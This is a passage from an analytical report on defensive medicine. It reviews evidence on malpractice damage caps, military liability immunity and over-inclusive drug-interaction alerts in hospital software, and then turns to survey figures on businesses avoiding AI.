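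Moghtaderi and colleagues compared the use of individual tests and procedures in the nine states with their use in 20 states that had no cap. Their data came from a random 5% sample of Medicare patients, about 2 million people a year from 1999 to 2011. After the caps, doctors in the nine states ordered about 5 more cardiac stress tests a year per 1,000 patients, up from a base of about 96. They also ordered about 6 more CT scans, from a base of 190, and 3 more MRI scans, from a base of 88, although the MRI result was only marginally significant. Invasive heart procedures did not rise and probably fell by a few per cent. The study found no change in mortality. These figures come from the 2017 draft of the paper; the final version appeared in 2019.

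The caps may not have caused the increase in imaging. Stress testing seems to have been growing faster in the nine states even before the caps, so the parallel trends assumption is doubtful. The increase in CT scans disappears when the model gives each state its own trend, though CT trends did not clearly differ before the caps. Moghtaderi and colleagues are more confident that imaging did not fall than that it rose. Bernard Black worked on both this study and the one with Paik and Hyman, so the two studies are not fully independent.

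If the caps did lead to more stress tests, doctors were probably using them in place of a more invasive test. A doctor who suspects blocked heart arteries can start with a stress test, which is safe but often ambiguous, or go straight to catheterisation, which involves threading a tube to the heart and gives a clearer answer. A companion study found that the total number of patients tested for blocked arteries didn't change after the caps, but more started with a stress test and fewer with catheterisation. Doctors also became less likely to follow a stress test with catheterisation, or to go on to a stent or bypass operation. They seem to have become more willing to accept some uncertainty once a mistake would cost them less.

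The researchers' university announced the companion study as *Evidence That Legal Reforms Which Reduce Malpractice Risk Decrease Defensive Medicine* (George Washington University, 2018). A rise in one test can indicate less defensive medicine if the test replaces something more drastic. A researcher who counted only stress tests would have concluded that defensive medicine had increased.

Caps could also increase testing by reducing negative defensive medicine. A doctor who stops turning away complicated patients will order tests for them. Total spending could therefore stay the same even if a cap led doctors to order fewer defensive tests and turn away fewer patients.

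### Emergency care with little threat of a lawsuit

A cap on damages limits what a patient can win but leaves the standard of care unchanged. Texas (in 2003) and Georgia and South Carolina (both in 2005) went further by requiring patients who sue over emergency care to prove gross negligence. This typically means showing that the doctor knew serious injury was likely and went ahead with "conscious indifference". Supporters and critics have described this standard as close to immunity.

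Waxman, Greenberg and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care*, tested whether emergency doctors became less cautious. According to RAND's press release, *Making It More Difficult to Sue Physicians for Malpractice May Not Reduce 'Defensive Medicine'* (RAND, 2014), they examined 3.8 million Medicare records from 1,166 emergency departments, covering 1997 to 2011, and compared the three states with their neighbours. They measured CT and MRI scans and hospital admissions, which doctors often describe as defensive, and the total charge for each visit.

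Neither scans nor admissions fell in any of the three states. Charges fell only in Georgia, by 3.6% (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 6.2%). This is surprising, because the legal change was large. All three states also adopted damage caps in the same years. In Texas, malpractice claims fell by 60% and payments by 70%, according to *Will malpractice reform prevent “defensive medicine”?* by Don McCanne of PNHP, a campaign group that favours a single public health insurer.

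Waxman and colleagues conclude that doctors are less motivated by legal risk than they believe. An emergency doctor may order a scan because they dislike risk in general, because colleagues do the same, or because it is the easiest way to deal with an uncertain case, and a change in the law removes none of these reasons.

Another possibility is that the laws reduced the risk of a lawsuit without reducing the fear of one. Carrier and colleagues found that doctors worry a great deal even in states where the risk is low. If the fear persisted, a law that protected hospitals from lawsuits over AI might also change little until their staff noticed and trusted it. However, some evidence suggests that reforms do affect how doctors feel. In surveys that Kessler describes, the effect that doctors said malpractice pressure had on their practice fell in states that adopted reforms, relative to other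 states.

Quinn, Chung and Kim (2023), in *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain*, argue that tort reform (changes to the law on civil claims such as malpractice suits) is a poor measure of the risk that doctors perceive. A damages cap of one or two million dollars may deter few lawsuits, and any effect on claims may take years to appear. The study therefore compared the number of paid malpractice claims in each state and year with how often emergency departments admitted patients with low-risk chest pain between 2008 and 2017. The admission rate averaged 16.6%, and was 3.7 percentage points higher for each additional paid claim per 100,000 residents. The study found no such association for heart attacks, where doctors have little choice about whether to admit the patient.

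The heart attack comparison is a good idea, but the model, as Quinn and colleagues describe it, has a serious weakness. They include permanent differences between states (*a*ₛ in the equation above) but mention no term like *g*ₜ, the change that all states share in a given year. Both paid claims and low-risk admissions fell over the decade, and Quinn and colleagues partly credit the fall in admissions to new guidelines and tools for identifying low-risk patients. These would have reduced admissions for mild chest pain but not for heart attacks, so they could have produced the same pattern even if doctors ignored lawsuits.

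### Patients who cannot sue

The US Military Health System, which insures service members and their families, comes closest to a setting without malpractice liability. Under the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *Feres v. United States*, active-duty patients cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base. The rule still affects about 1.33 million active-duty service members, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *The Feres Doctrine* (2026), a brief that criticises the rule. Retirees and service members' dependents can sue over treatment in the same military hospitals. Everyone in the system, including active-duty members, can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital.

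Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity*, used these differences to estimate what doctors do when a patient can't sue. Comparing soldiers on and off base would not be enough, since military and civilian hospitals differ in many other ways. But those differences should also show up among dependents and retirees, whose right to sue is the same in both places. With invented costs, the comparison works like this:

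| Average cost of a hospital stay | On base | Off base | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active-duty patients | $9,000 (cannot sue) | $10,000 (can sue) | −10% |
| Dependents and retirees | $9,500 (can sue) | $10,000 (can sue) | −5% |

Care on base costs 5% less than care off base here, even for patients who can sue, so immunity accounts for only the other 5 percentage points of the difference in cost for soldiers.

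This comparison could still mislead if, for example, soldiers with complicated illnesses tended to go off base while dependents with the same illnesses didn't. Frakes and Gruber therefore also studied what happened when the military closed a series of base hospitals. The closures moved many soldiers from hospitals where they couldn't sue to ones where they could, for reasons unrelated to their health.

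The two approaches gave similar results. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued*, a 2018 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the study covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. It found that patients who couldn't sue received 22% less diagnostic testing and about 5% less inpatient care. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients had worse outcomes, including deaths and readmissions, but did not consider this conclusive. In the published paper, they call the evidence on spending "suggestive".

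They also warn against applying the numbers directly to other hospitals. Military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so they have less to gain from ordering extra tests. Liability might have a larger or smaller effect on doctors who earn a fee for each test. Soldiers are also healthier than most patients, and it isn't clear whether doctors are more or less defensive with healthy people.

The study could underestimate the effect of liability for another reason. Military doctors treat soldiers and dependents in the same hospitals, often for the same conditions. If they develop one set of habits for everyone, fear of a lawsuit from a dependent will affect how they treat soldiers too, and comparing the two groups will not capture that part of the effect.

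Immunity reduced testing in military hospitals, but near-immunity made no difference in emergency departments, and the reason is unclear. The military rule is absolute and had been in place for half a century when the study began, while emergency doctors in Texas had trained under the ordinary standard and could still face some lawsuits. Customs may take longer to change than laws. The patients also differed, since Frakes and Gruber studied inpatients and Waxman and colleagues studied older people arriving at an emergency department.

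A 5% saving can sound large or small. The paper describes fear of malpractice litigation as "a key determinant" of how American doctors treat patients. In an interview about the study, *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers make the more modest claim that defensive medicine is real but has a limited effect on national health spending. The second description seems fairer to anyone who expected lawsuits to explain most unnecessary care.

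### Why immunity can increase treatment

*Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) found the opposite effect in childbirth, where immunity increased the use of caesareans and the intensity of treatment, again with no measurable harm to patients. The study used the same base closures and also compared births to the same mother, which removes any lasting differences between women who give birth on and off base.

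Liability can encourage or discourage caesareans, depending on whether waiting or operating carries the larger risk of a lawsuit. A doctor who waits too long for a natural birth may be sued if the baby is injured, which is why people often describe caesareans as defensive. But a caesarean is major surgery, and the doctor can also be sued if it goes wrong.

A simple model makes this clearer. Let *v* be the doctor's reasons for operating apart from lawsuits, including the benefit to the patient, the fee and convenience, minus the reasons against. Let *N* be the expected legal cost of not operating and *D* the expected legal cost of operating. The doctor operates if

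*v* + *N* − *D* > 0.

Under immunity, *N* and *D* disappear and the doctor operates if *v* > 0. Suppose *v* is −1, *N* is 3 and *D* is 1. Then *v* + *N* − *D* is +1, so the doctor operates only because of the legal risk, and immunity would prevent the operation. If *v* is +1, *N* is 1 and *D* is 3, the total is −1. In this case, the legal risk stops the doctor from operating, and immunity would lead to an extra operation.

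For a blood test or a scan, *D* is usually close to zero because patients rarely sue over a test they didn't need, so immunity should reduce testing, as it did in the military. For surgery, *D* can be large, so immunity could either increase or reduce the number of operations. The model leaves out substitution between tests, so it can't explain the extra stress tests after the caps of the 2000s.

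The balance also varies between patients. Two studies of damage caps found fewer caesareans among lower-risk pregnancies, where the operation is less often medically necessary. Another found fewer among women who received timely prenatal care and more among those who received late care or none. An average over all births could hide both effects.

Extra operations that doctors perform when they are immune from lawsuits don't necessarily benefit patients. Where doctors earn more from a risky procedure, the threat of a lawsuit can keep them from performing it too often. Salaried military obstetricians have less financial motive, so convenience or a preference for surgery may matter more. Frakes and Gruber's finding of no measurable harm doesn't show that the extra caesareans were useful.

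### What a hundred results add up to

In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms, most of it on caps on damages for pain and suffering. They gave most weight to studies that follow changes over time, such as difference-in-differences studies, and less to comparisons of states at a single moment.

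| Outcome | What the review found |
| --- | --- |
| Malpractice risk | In the stronger studies of caps and general reform, ten decreases, three null results and no increases |
| Diagnostic testing | No clear change |
| Obstetric procedures | No clear change: across all reforms, ten reductions, ten increases and 30 null results |
| Other services | Fewer heart procedures and antibiotic prescriptions after caps |
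| Number of doctors | More after caps in several studies, no change in others |
| Patient outcomes | Mostly no detectable change, with some improvements and some harm |

The null result for testing does not fit the usual account of defensive medicine well, because unnecessary tests are its best-known form. The military study found a clear reduction in testing, but complete immunity is a much bigger change than a cap. One study of state reforms found fewer X-ray orders after caps, Moghtaderi and colleagues found more imaging, and others found no effect.

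Studies of the number of doctors suggest that caps may reduce negative defensive medicine. One found that caps increased the supply of doctors in specialties with a high malpractice risk but not in low-risk ones, as one would expect if liability had been driving doctors away. Another found no overall increase but more doctors in rural areas. A cap might therefore help places like Chester County, which had no full-time neurosurgeon during Pennsylvania's insurance crisis, even if it has no effect on how many scans doctors order.

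Courtemanche and Garuccio also conclude that caps reduce overall health care use and spending. This seems too strong. Of the stronger studies of caps they list on this question, one found fewer surgeries, admissions and outpatient visits, while two found higher spending on doctors' services and no clear change in hospital spending. Much of the support comes from comparisons they consider less reliable.

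A grant from the Kentucky Hospital Association supported the review. Hospitals benefit from lower malpractice costs, so the association has an interest in the findings, although the paper states that the views in it are not the association's. Readers can check for bias by looking at how the review treats null results, which make up a large share of the evidence.

A null result can mean that a reform had no effect, or that the study was too imprecise to detect one. If half the studies of an outcome find an improvement and half detect no effect, Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that the reform helps in "at least some cases". This is reasonable, but they don't apply the same rule to harm. Some of the studies they cite found that caps on damages harmed patients, and most of the rest detected no effect. By their rule, caps do harm in at least some cases, but they write in the abstract that the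 evidence points to no detrimental effects on patient outcomes.

They also identify a problem with many of the older studies. When states adopt caps in different years, the standard regression partly uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. Suppose one state adopts a cap in 2003 and its scan rate falls gradually for five years. A second state adopts a cap in 2005, and its rate falls at the same speed. Compared with the first state, the second seems not to have changed, so the regression underestimates the effect. The bias can also go the other way. Economists have developed methods that avoid this problem, but few studies of malpractice reform have used them.

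### Telling defensive care from useful care

Courtemanche and Garuccio use patient outcomes to test whether care was defensive. If doctors stop providing a service when liability falls, the service was probably defensive if patients do no worse, and at least some of it was valuable if they do worse. By this test, much of the extra diagnostic testing of military patients who could sue was defensive, and so were some of the heart procedures that became less common after caps on damages.

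This meaning of "defensive" is narrower than OTA's, which also covers care that helps the patient. A study can use the fall in testing under immunity to establish the doctors' motive without settling whether the tests were worth having. Patient outcomes are the evidence on that question.

Outcomes such as death are often too crude to show whether patients are harmed when doctors order fewer tests. In a hypothetical study of two groups of 100,000 patients, about 2,000 people in each group would normally die within a year. If doctors stopped ordering a test for 5,000 patients in one group, and 1% of those patients died as a result, there would be 50 additional deaths. But the two groups could easily differ by 100 deaths through chance alone, so a researcher would probably find "no measurable effect on mortality". The problem is worse among healthy patients such as soldiers, because few of them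 die. Deaths and readmissions also miss much of what patients care about, such as pain or a diagnosis that comes two years late.

A reform may also help some patients and hurt others. If a cap attracts more surgeons to a state, patients who used to wait too long for an operation will do better. Their gains could cancel out the harm to patients who no longer get a useful test, leaving the average outcome unchanged. A researcher would then wrongly conclude that the test had been worthless.

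The inference can also fail in the other direction. Doctors who face less risk of being sued might pay less attention or put in less effort, and outcomes would then get worse even if every service they had dropped was useless. And if a defensive practice has become customary, doctors may keep it after the law changes, so a study like that of Waxman and colleagues would not detect it.

Some studies found that caps made care less safe. Courtemanche and Garuccio cite Cotet (2012), who found more deaths from medical or surgical complications after caps, and Zabinski and Black (2022), who found more non-fatal patient safety incidents but no change in deaths after hospital treatment. Currie and MacLeod (2008) found that caps increased both caesareans and complications in childbirth. Other studies found no effect on birth outcomes, and two found fewer deaths from non-vehicle accidents after caps.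 A minority of studies found harm, but their results are what one would expect if the threat of a lawsuit makes some doctors more careful.

Even a reform that reduced waste without affecting anyone's health would have a drawback that these outcomes don't measure. Courtemanche and Garuccio point out that abolishing malpractice liability would eliminate defensive medicine and probably attract more doctors, but patients injured by negligence would get no compensation. Kessler, drawing on the Harvard study of New York hospitals, reports that even with liability in place, only one in 15 patients injured through negligence receives any compensation, and that five sixths of the cases that end in compensation show no evidence of negligence.

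## Drug-interaction warnings in hospital software

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the hospital's software warns of known interactions with the patient's other drugs. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings, in some hospitals more than nine in ten. One explanation is that the companies selling the software warn about almost everything because they fear a lawsuit over an interaction they left out. Patients can sue these companies as well as the doctors who use the software. This is probably the best-documented case of fear of liability making software overcautious, though the evidence that there are too many warnings is much stronger than the evidence about why. The software is far simpler than current AI, since it mostly looks up pairs of drugs in a list.

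### From order to warning

Hospital software uses lists of interacting drug pairs, each with a severity grade. First DataBank, one of the main US suppliers of such lists, grades interactions as contraindicated (doctors should not combine the drugs), severe, intermediate or mild. When a doctor enters an order, the system checks the new drug against every drug the patient already takes. If it finds a pair above a chosen grade, it displays a warning, and the doctor has to override it or cancel the order.

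Suppose a doctor orders a macrolide antibiotic for a patient who takes a statin for high cholesterol. Some macrolides raise the level of some statins in the blood, which can damage muscle. A warning about this is much more useful to a doctor who has forgotten the interaction than to one who already plans to pause the statin, but the system usually can't distinguish between them.

At Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, one order could set off as many as 18 medication warnings. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019), warnings about interactions, allergies and duplicate orders appeared together in the same font and colour, and one click dismissed them all. When many warnings are irrelevant, doctors tend to stop reading them, including the few that matter, a pattern researchers call alert fatigue.

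### The fear of a missing warning

Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012) gives the fullest version of the liability explanation. Lawyers advise vendors that leaving out an interaction could lead to a product liability claim. Vendors respond with "massively over-inclusive" warnings, and use their contracts to stop hospitals from changing the severity levels. Doctors can't read every warning, so they stop paying attention to them. The system logs each warning that a doctor ignores, and a patient's lawyer could use that log as evidence of negligence.

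The vendor therefore reduces its own legal risk by increasing the doctor's. A doctor might reasonably prefer no warnings to a system that gives too many to read and records which ones went unread. *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, a 2011 commentary by Greenberg and Ridgely, called this a "perverse equilibrium" that leaves patients, doctors and hospitals all worse off.

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues made the point about contracts in the journal *Health Affairs* in 2011, writing that vendors limit customisation for fear of liability. They thought shorter, better-chosen lists would carry little legal risk. They wanted vendors, healthcare providers and the federal government to work together on better systems, according to HealthExec's *Q&A* with Kesselheim.

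The evidence for the first step, the lawyers' advice, is thin. Ridgely and Greenberg cite one earlier article for it and quote no vendor or lawyer. They cite their own two-page commentary for the claim that vendors respond by warning too much.

They checked whether past court cases justified the worry about liability. In a national database of verdicts and settlements, a search for drug interactions returned 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against doctors over an interaction. A search for "medical malpractice" returned more than 10,000. They found almost nothing relevant in appeal decisions, which set precedents, and reported that no court had yet applied product liability to computer software. Some of the records went back to 1982, before most hospitals had software that warned of interactions, so the vendors' caution is unlikely to be the main reason cases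 were scarce.

A single notorious case can still frighten people. In the Libby Zion case of the 1980s, a patient died after an alleged drug interaction, and the doctors were found negligent at trial. Nobody appealed, so the verdict set no precedent, but the controversy led New York to limit trainee doctors' hours and influenced training across the country.

A long list of warnings may not be the safest choice for a vendor. Ridgely and Greenberg point out that a patient could argue that the number of warnings made them useless and was itself a design defect. Locking the settings may also be a legal mistake, because a vendor that forbids changes gives up the defence that a hospital's modifications contributed to the injury.

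### What an override means

In the early studies that Ridgely and Greenberg cite, doctors went ahead with their orders after 88 or 89% of warnings. In another early study they cite, doctors rated only one warning in nine as helpful. Later figures are often as high. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction warnings in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, published in January 2026, reports that override rates for medication warnings of all kinds can exceed 90%.

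Doctors sometimes override a smaller share of warnings. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 interaction warnings from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices used a list with fewer unimportant interactions, and doctors accepted 40% of the warnings.

Doctors who override a warning may still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%), though some may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

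In the Harvard-affiliated practices, reviewers examined 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. Some of the rest involved drug combinations that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure or damage the heart.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 systematic review, describes a study that found 11.4 actual or potential adverse drug events (injuries caused by medicines) per 100 inappropriately overridden interaction warnings, compared with 2.0 per 100 appropriately overridden ones. This suggests that some warnings are worth reading, but not that doctors missed them because there were too many others.

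### One hospital, two systems

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston spent years trimming the interaction list in its own prescribing system, using published research and feedback from doctors. In May 2015, it switched to a commercial system with a list from First DataBank. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared the two systems in three adult intensive care units, using data from October to December in 2011 and 2015.

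Their headline figures, 1,030 and 5,535, are easy to misread. They count only the warnings that staff overrode, and they cover four types of warning:

| | Hospital's own system, 2011 | Commercial system, 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 684 | 783 |
| Medication orders | 42,097 | 36,800 |
| Overridden interaction warnings | 326 | 4,566 |
| Overridden allergy warnings | 486 | 697 |
| Overridden warnings about a patient's age | 207 | 4 |
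| Overridden warnings about kidney function | 11 | 268 |
| All overridden warnings | 1,030 | 5,535 |
| Share of interaction warnings overridden | 72.9% | 97.0% |

Interaction warnings accounted for almost the whole increase in overrides, partly because the new system let staff override every warning. The old system blocked the most dangerous combinations outright and showed the mildest interactions only as information, so staff could override only the middle grade. Many warnings were also repeats. If each warning is counted only once per patient, overridden interaction warnings rose from 148 to 1,390.

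The override rates imply that staff accepted about 120 of the roughly 450 interaction warnings they could override in the old system, and about 140 of roughly 4,700 in the new one. With the new system, staff saw about ten times as many warnings but accepted only slightly more.

Staff also became less responsive to similar warnings. The anti-nausea drug ondansetron can disturb the heart's rhythm when a patient takes it with certain other drugs. Staff accepted 32% of warnings about such combinations in the old system but only 7% in the new one. Alert fatigue may explain this, but the new system also showed warnings later, when the doctor was ready to sign, and let doctors dismiss several at once. Most of the staff the researchers asked thought this timing disrupted their work.

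A longer list can therefore be less safe. Let *H* be the harm that the existing warnings would prevent if doctors acted on all of them, and *r* the share that doctors do act on. Adding warnings that could prevent a further harm *h* lowers this share to *r*′. The longer list prevents more harm only if

*r*′(*H* + *h*) > *rH*.

If *r* fell from 32% to 7%, as it did for ondansetron, the added warnings would have to be worth about three and a half times as much as all the old ones. This assumes that the longer list caused the whole fall, and that accepting a warning always helps the patient. A vendor that worries only about lawsuits over missing warnings has no reason to do this calculation, because *r* doesn't affect its risk of being sued.

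Wong and colleagues found no evidence that the change harmed anyone. They looked at 73 overridden warnings about contraindicated combinations, the most dangerous category on the list. In 43 of these cases the patient received both drugs, and a pharmacist who reviewed the records found no adverse drug events.

With no events in 43 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%, and some of the harms are rare, hard to diagnose or slow to appear. But the result fits the view that doctors had good reasons to override the warnings. The hospital's old system had put only 12 of the 73 in its most dangerous category. The study is therefore good evidence that the commercial list was too long, but it provides no evidence that the list's length injured patients.

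### Switching warnings off

If too many warnings cause doctors to ignore the important ones, removing the less important ones should help. Bayview tried this in January 2014, when it stopped showing warnings for interactions of intermediate severity and kept only those for severe and contraindicated ones. In the 2019 study, the share of medication orders that set off any warning fell from 25.6% in the five months before the change to 16.0% in the five months after.

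The researchers looked separately at orders that triggered only one warning, so they could tell which warning the doctor was responding to. Among these orders, interaction warnings fell from 19,217 to 4,461, and the share that doctors accepted rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Doctors still overrode 96% of warnings about supposedly severe interactions.

Even this increase may not show that doctors were paying more attention. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate warnings in the earlier period. If doctors had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same increase without any change in behaviour. Doctors did not pay more attention to other warnings either. They still accepted 7.7% of warnings about duplicate orders, and their acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%.

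The number of accepted interaction warnings also fell, from 398 to 175. Some of the lost warnings might have prevented an injury, while others might have led doctors to cancel a good order. The study measured acceptance rather than harm, so it can't show which was more common. Earlier attempts to reduce warnings had mixed results, and in two of them the share that doctors accepted did not change.

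Brigham and Women's made a similar cut in 2016, when it hid warnings about interactions of medium severity. That removed about half of the interaction warnings that staff had been overriding, but Wong and colleagues note that it also removed some important ones. One concerned the antipsychotic quetiapine, which intensive care patients often receive alongside other drugs that affect the heart's rhythm. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to switch off warnings for individual drug pairs instead of a whole severity level.

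Making the important warnings harder to dismiss can also be risky. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review from October 2025, describes a warning that was almost impossible to override and led to clinically important delays in treatment. Warnings can also do a lot of good. Ridgely and Greenberg cite a review of ten studies of systems that support prescribing decisions. Five of the studies found a significant fall in adverse drug events, and none found an increase.

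### How much of this is due to liability?

Many hospitals could change their settings, so vendors may not have prevented them from shortening the list, which weakens the liability explanation. According to *Comparison of clinical knowledge management capabilities* (2011), seven of nine vendors let customers control how the system was configured and updated. This control may not have included the severity of every interaction, but a federal rule issued in 2010 required certified systems to let certain users, such as administrators, adjust interaction warnings.

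Bayview and Brigham and Women's both shortened their lists without waiting for a change in the law. By January 2026, hospitals were customising drug databases at every level from the healthcare system to the individual user, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. Many were still struggling to balance safety against alert fatigue, and locked settings can't be the main reason for that.

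Some hospitals choose to show too many warnings. *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users* describes a private hospital in Sydney that introduced a new records system in 2015 and turned on every type of medication warning available to prescribers. It soon limited the display to severe warnings. The hospital may have turned on every warning because it feared blame, or because it assumed that more warnings would be safer.

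Poor data is another likely cause. If experts can't agree which interactions matter, a vendor's easiest choice is to include nearly all of them, regardless of legal advice. The Bayview researchers mention a study in which a warning's official severity did not correlate with the number of clinicians who thought it could safely be turned off. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024) lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent databases among the reasons for high override rates.

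Trimming a list also takes resources that a small hospital lacks. Brigham and Women's had a multidisciplinary expert committee and years of feedback. Its old system shows that an American hospital exposed to malpractice suits could still choose a short list. But the hospital benefited when its doctors paid attention to warnings, while a vendor would mostly have borne the risk of leaving something out. The contrast therefore fits the liability explanation about as well as the simpler one, that nobody else had done the work.

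Government subsidies gave hospitals a reason to install interaction checks whether or not the checks worked well. From 2011, hospitals and doctors had to use the checks to qualify for federal payments for electronic records. During the consultation on the rule, some people asked the government to limit the checks to the most critical drugs because of alert fatigue. Officials acknowledged the problem but declined, saying that judging individual warnings was beyond the rule's scope.

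Hospitals abroad may use lists designed for the American market, so high override rates in Saudi Arabia do not rule out American law as a cause. For example, *Barriers and Facilitators to Implementation of Medication Decision Support Systems* examined a South Korean system that was based on the commercial Medi-Span database and had an override rate of 65.8%. The system met the American certification standard for controlling warnings, but control was centralised, and staff complained that they couldn't adjust the warnings they received.

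Fear of liability may have influenced the vendor's default list more than hospitals' later changes to it. Still, a hospital creates a record of its approval when it switches off a warning, but not when it keeps the default list. The Bayview researchers mention that hospitals might worry about the legal consequences of turning warnings off, though their own hospital did so. No study appears to have measured how many warnings vendors or hospitals would remove if nobody could sue them.

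### The proposal for an agreed list

Ridgely and Greenberg wanted experts to agree on a list of clinically significant interactions, which vendors could use free of charge. If medical societies endorsed the list, that would help make it part of the standard of care, so a doctor would be less exposed to liability if a patient was harmed by an interaction not on it. Federal agencies could also certify the list or require it as a condition of the subsidies.

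Another of their options was full approval of the software by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, approval would probably block product liability claims in state courts. Vendors could then shorten their lists with less fear of lawsuits, but the approval process would be expensive.

Their last option was a safe harbour, a law protecting those who follow a stated standard. Under it, a court could not treat a doctor's use of the agreed list, instead of a longer one, as evidence of negligence. Doctors would remain liable for other prescribing mistakes. Congress could extend the protection to vendors by providing that software is not defective merely because users can reduce its warnings. Ridgely and Greenberg doubted that Congress would be justified in overriding state law, because they had found no good evidence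 that a shorter list would increase anyone's legal risk.

Hoffman and Podgurski (2012), in *Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, objected to a list of drug combinations that are always contraindicated. They wanted each warning to include the risk, the evidence for it, anything that might reduce it, and the doctor's options, so that doctors could make better decisions instead of losing the freedom to decide. The objection is strongest against a system that blocks the listed combinations. If the list only determines which warnings appear, doctors keep their discretion. Someone would also still need to decide when to show the more informative warnings. Hoffman and Podgurski accepted this and set out a process for deciding.

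Jodi Daniel, a policy director at the federal office that had funded Ridgely and Greenberg's work, gave a more sceptical reply in *Addressing Liability and Clinical Decision Support* (Daniel, 2012). She agreed that a common list could help but expected it to be slow and expensive to create, and hard to keep up to date as medical knowledge changed. She also drew attention to contracts in which hospitals take on the vendor's liability, which leaves vendors little reason to fix alert fatigue.

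This suggests a different remedy from a safe harbour. A vendor that fears lawsuits over missing warnings may need protection from them, but one that has left its customers to bear the consequences of bad design may need more liability. The same vendor could be in both positions, because its contract with a hospital doesn't stop a patient from suing it.

Ridgely and Greenberg had already reported that the federal project to draw up the list was struggling to reach a consensus. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* (2013) acknowledged that existing lists caused too many warnings, but its expert panel opposed limiting which grades of warning doctors would see. One worry was that doctors and pharmacists would communicate less well if they saw different warnings.

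The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) later funded a series of expert meetings on the problem. The report posted by AHRQ (2024) recommends that a consensus panel, supervised by a national organisation, grade the interactions, and calls for research on how to reduce irrelevant warnings safely. Congress appears never to have passed the safe harbour. In 2019 the Bayview researchers were still asking for broadly accepted recommendations so that each hospital would not have to assess every warning itself. All prescribing systems in the Netherlands already used a national interaction database when Ridgely and Greenberg made their proposal.

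## Businesses that avoid or forbid AI

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The others most often tell officials that they have no use for it or don't know enough about it. Legal worries are common among businesses that have considered AI and rejected it, but many of them also lack the expertise to use it.

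### How many businesses use AI

Estimates of AI use vary widely depending on who is surveyed and what counts as use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of US businesses using AI at 17 to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so a factory that uses AI only to write advertisements counts as a user.

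*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to a longer set of AI questions that the bureau asked that winter. It found that 18% of firms used AI, but these firms employed 32% of the workforce, because large firms use it more. Surveys of senior executives produce much higher figures. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) cites one in which 78% of US firms and 71% of UK firms used at least one AI technology. In the ONS's own survey, the share of UK businesses with ten or more employees that used AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to 35% in June 2026.

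Surveys of workers measure use by individuals rather than by businesses. Gallup reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% use it daily.

All these figures could miss defensive non-use inside firms that count as adopters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of US firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. A bank that uses AI for marketing counts as an AI user even if its lawyers have forbidden AI in lending decisions, where it might help customers most.

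### The reasons non-users give

The Census Bureau asked businesses that neither used AI nor planned to within six months for their reasons, and allowed more than one answer. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that state's results, which closely track the national ones. About 63% said AI was not applicable to their business. Roughly 22% each cited a lack of knowledge about AI and concerns about privacy or security, while only 7% cited cost.

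One reason on the bureau's list was that laws and regulations were an obstacle. Smith gives no figure for it, and it is an imperfect measure of defensiveness anyway, because it doesn't quite cover a business that may lawfully use AI but is afraid of being sued over it.

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, lists a reason closer to fear of liability, "a lack of clarity about the legal consequences" (as reproduced by AllThatStats). *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), reports that in Eurostat's 2025 results, more than half of businesses with ten or more staff that had ever considered using AI cited legal uncertainty. Euronews (2026) reports Eurostat's results as shares of all businesses, and on that basis the figure is 7.5%.

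| Reason for not using AI | North Carolina businesses with no plans to use it | EU businesses that had considered it | All EU businesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No use for it | 63% | 17.8% | 2.1% |
| Lack of knowledge or expertise | 22% | 70.3% | Most cited reason |
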